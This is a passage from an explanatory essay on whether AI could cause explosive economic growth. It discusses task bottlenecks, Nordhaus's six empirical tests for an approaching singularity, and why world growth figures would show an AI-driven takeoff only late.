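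The remaining human tasks could still hold growth back. Suppose that producing something takes ten steps of equal length, one after another, and AI makes nine of them instantaneous. Output rises tenfold, but adding more AI systems can't raise it further. The model behind the 13% threshold excludes such bottlenecks because it assumes that more AI work on the automated tasks can always make up for a shortage of human work on the others.

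The economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such tasks "weak links". According to Ryu's *Impact of AI on science part2 beyond productivity debate*, they estimate that output will be 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than it would be without an AI acceleration. That adds roughly 0.3 percentage points to annual growth up to 2040, and an average of about half a point up to 2060.

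Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter, but argue that AI can overcome them if it automates new tasks fast enough. In the ten-step example, output doubles each time the remaining human share of the work halves. If that share halves every twenty years, output grows about 3.5% a year. For 30% growth, it would have to halve about every two and a half years. The disagreement is therefore largely about how quickly AI can take over the last and hardest tasks, and economic history provides little evidence about that.

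### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus looked for signs that a singularity, which he defined for this purpose as growth above 20% a year, was already approaching. In his theory, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. If it is above 1, the economy can rely more and more on computers as they get cheaper, and growth speeds up. If it is below 1, the inputs that improve slowly limit growth. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and technology that makes capital 10% more productive each year, growth rises sharply after about 70 years.

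He derived six tests from this theory and applied them to American data up to about 2015.

| What the theory predicts | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, and 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, with the threshold around 2100 |
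| Capital growing ever faster than output | A slowly falling ratio since 1960 | Negative |
| Rising share of information technology in all capital | A modest rise | Positive, with the threshold over 100 years away |
| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | No broad gains | Negative |

He also checked whether consumers were spending a growing share of their money on the goods that improve fastest. The share was falling slightly, which lowered total growth by about 0.1% a year.

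These tests are sensible because they check for changes that should appear before output explodes. Their results are good evidence that no singularity was under way in the United States in 2015. The distant dates are much less reliable because Nordhaus got them by extending recent trends, and under the theory he was testing, those trends would speed up. His data also predate the AI systems now most important to the debate. He hoped economists would repeat the tests and track the results over time, and the tests are more useful for that than for forecasting.

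### What growth figures can show so far

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth differ widely. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth over the next few years, while the research group Epoch AI suggests growth could exceed 20% a year under certain conditions. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, see no sign that the two sides are converging.

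World output has not accelerated so far. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to Epoch AI figures that Davidson and colleagues cite. At that rate, it grows more than a hundredfold in four years. Yet the world economy is still growing by only 3% to 3.5% a year.

That would be strong evidence against a repaired loop if output responded immediately, but it probably would not. Christiano imagines an automated part of the economy that doubles every one to two years. When this sector is 1% of the economy, it adds about half a percentage point to annual growth, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year. It would take three to seven years to reach 10% of the economy, when it would add about 5 points, and a year or two later it would add 10. Even a real explosion could therefore barely show in world growth figures until a few years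 before it dominated them.
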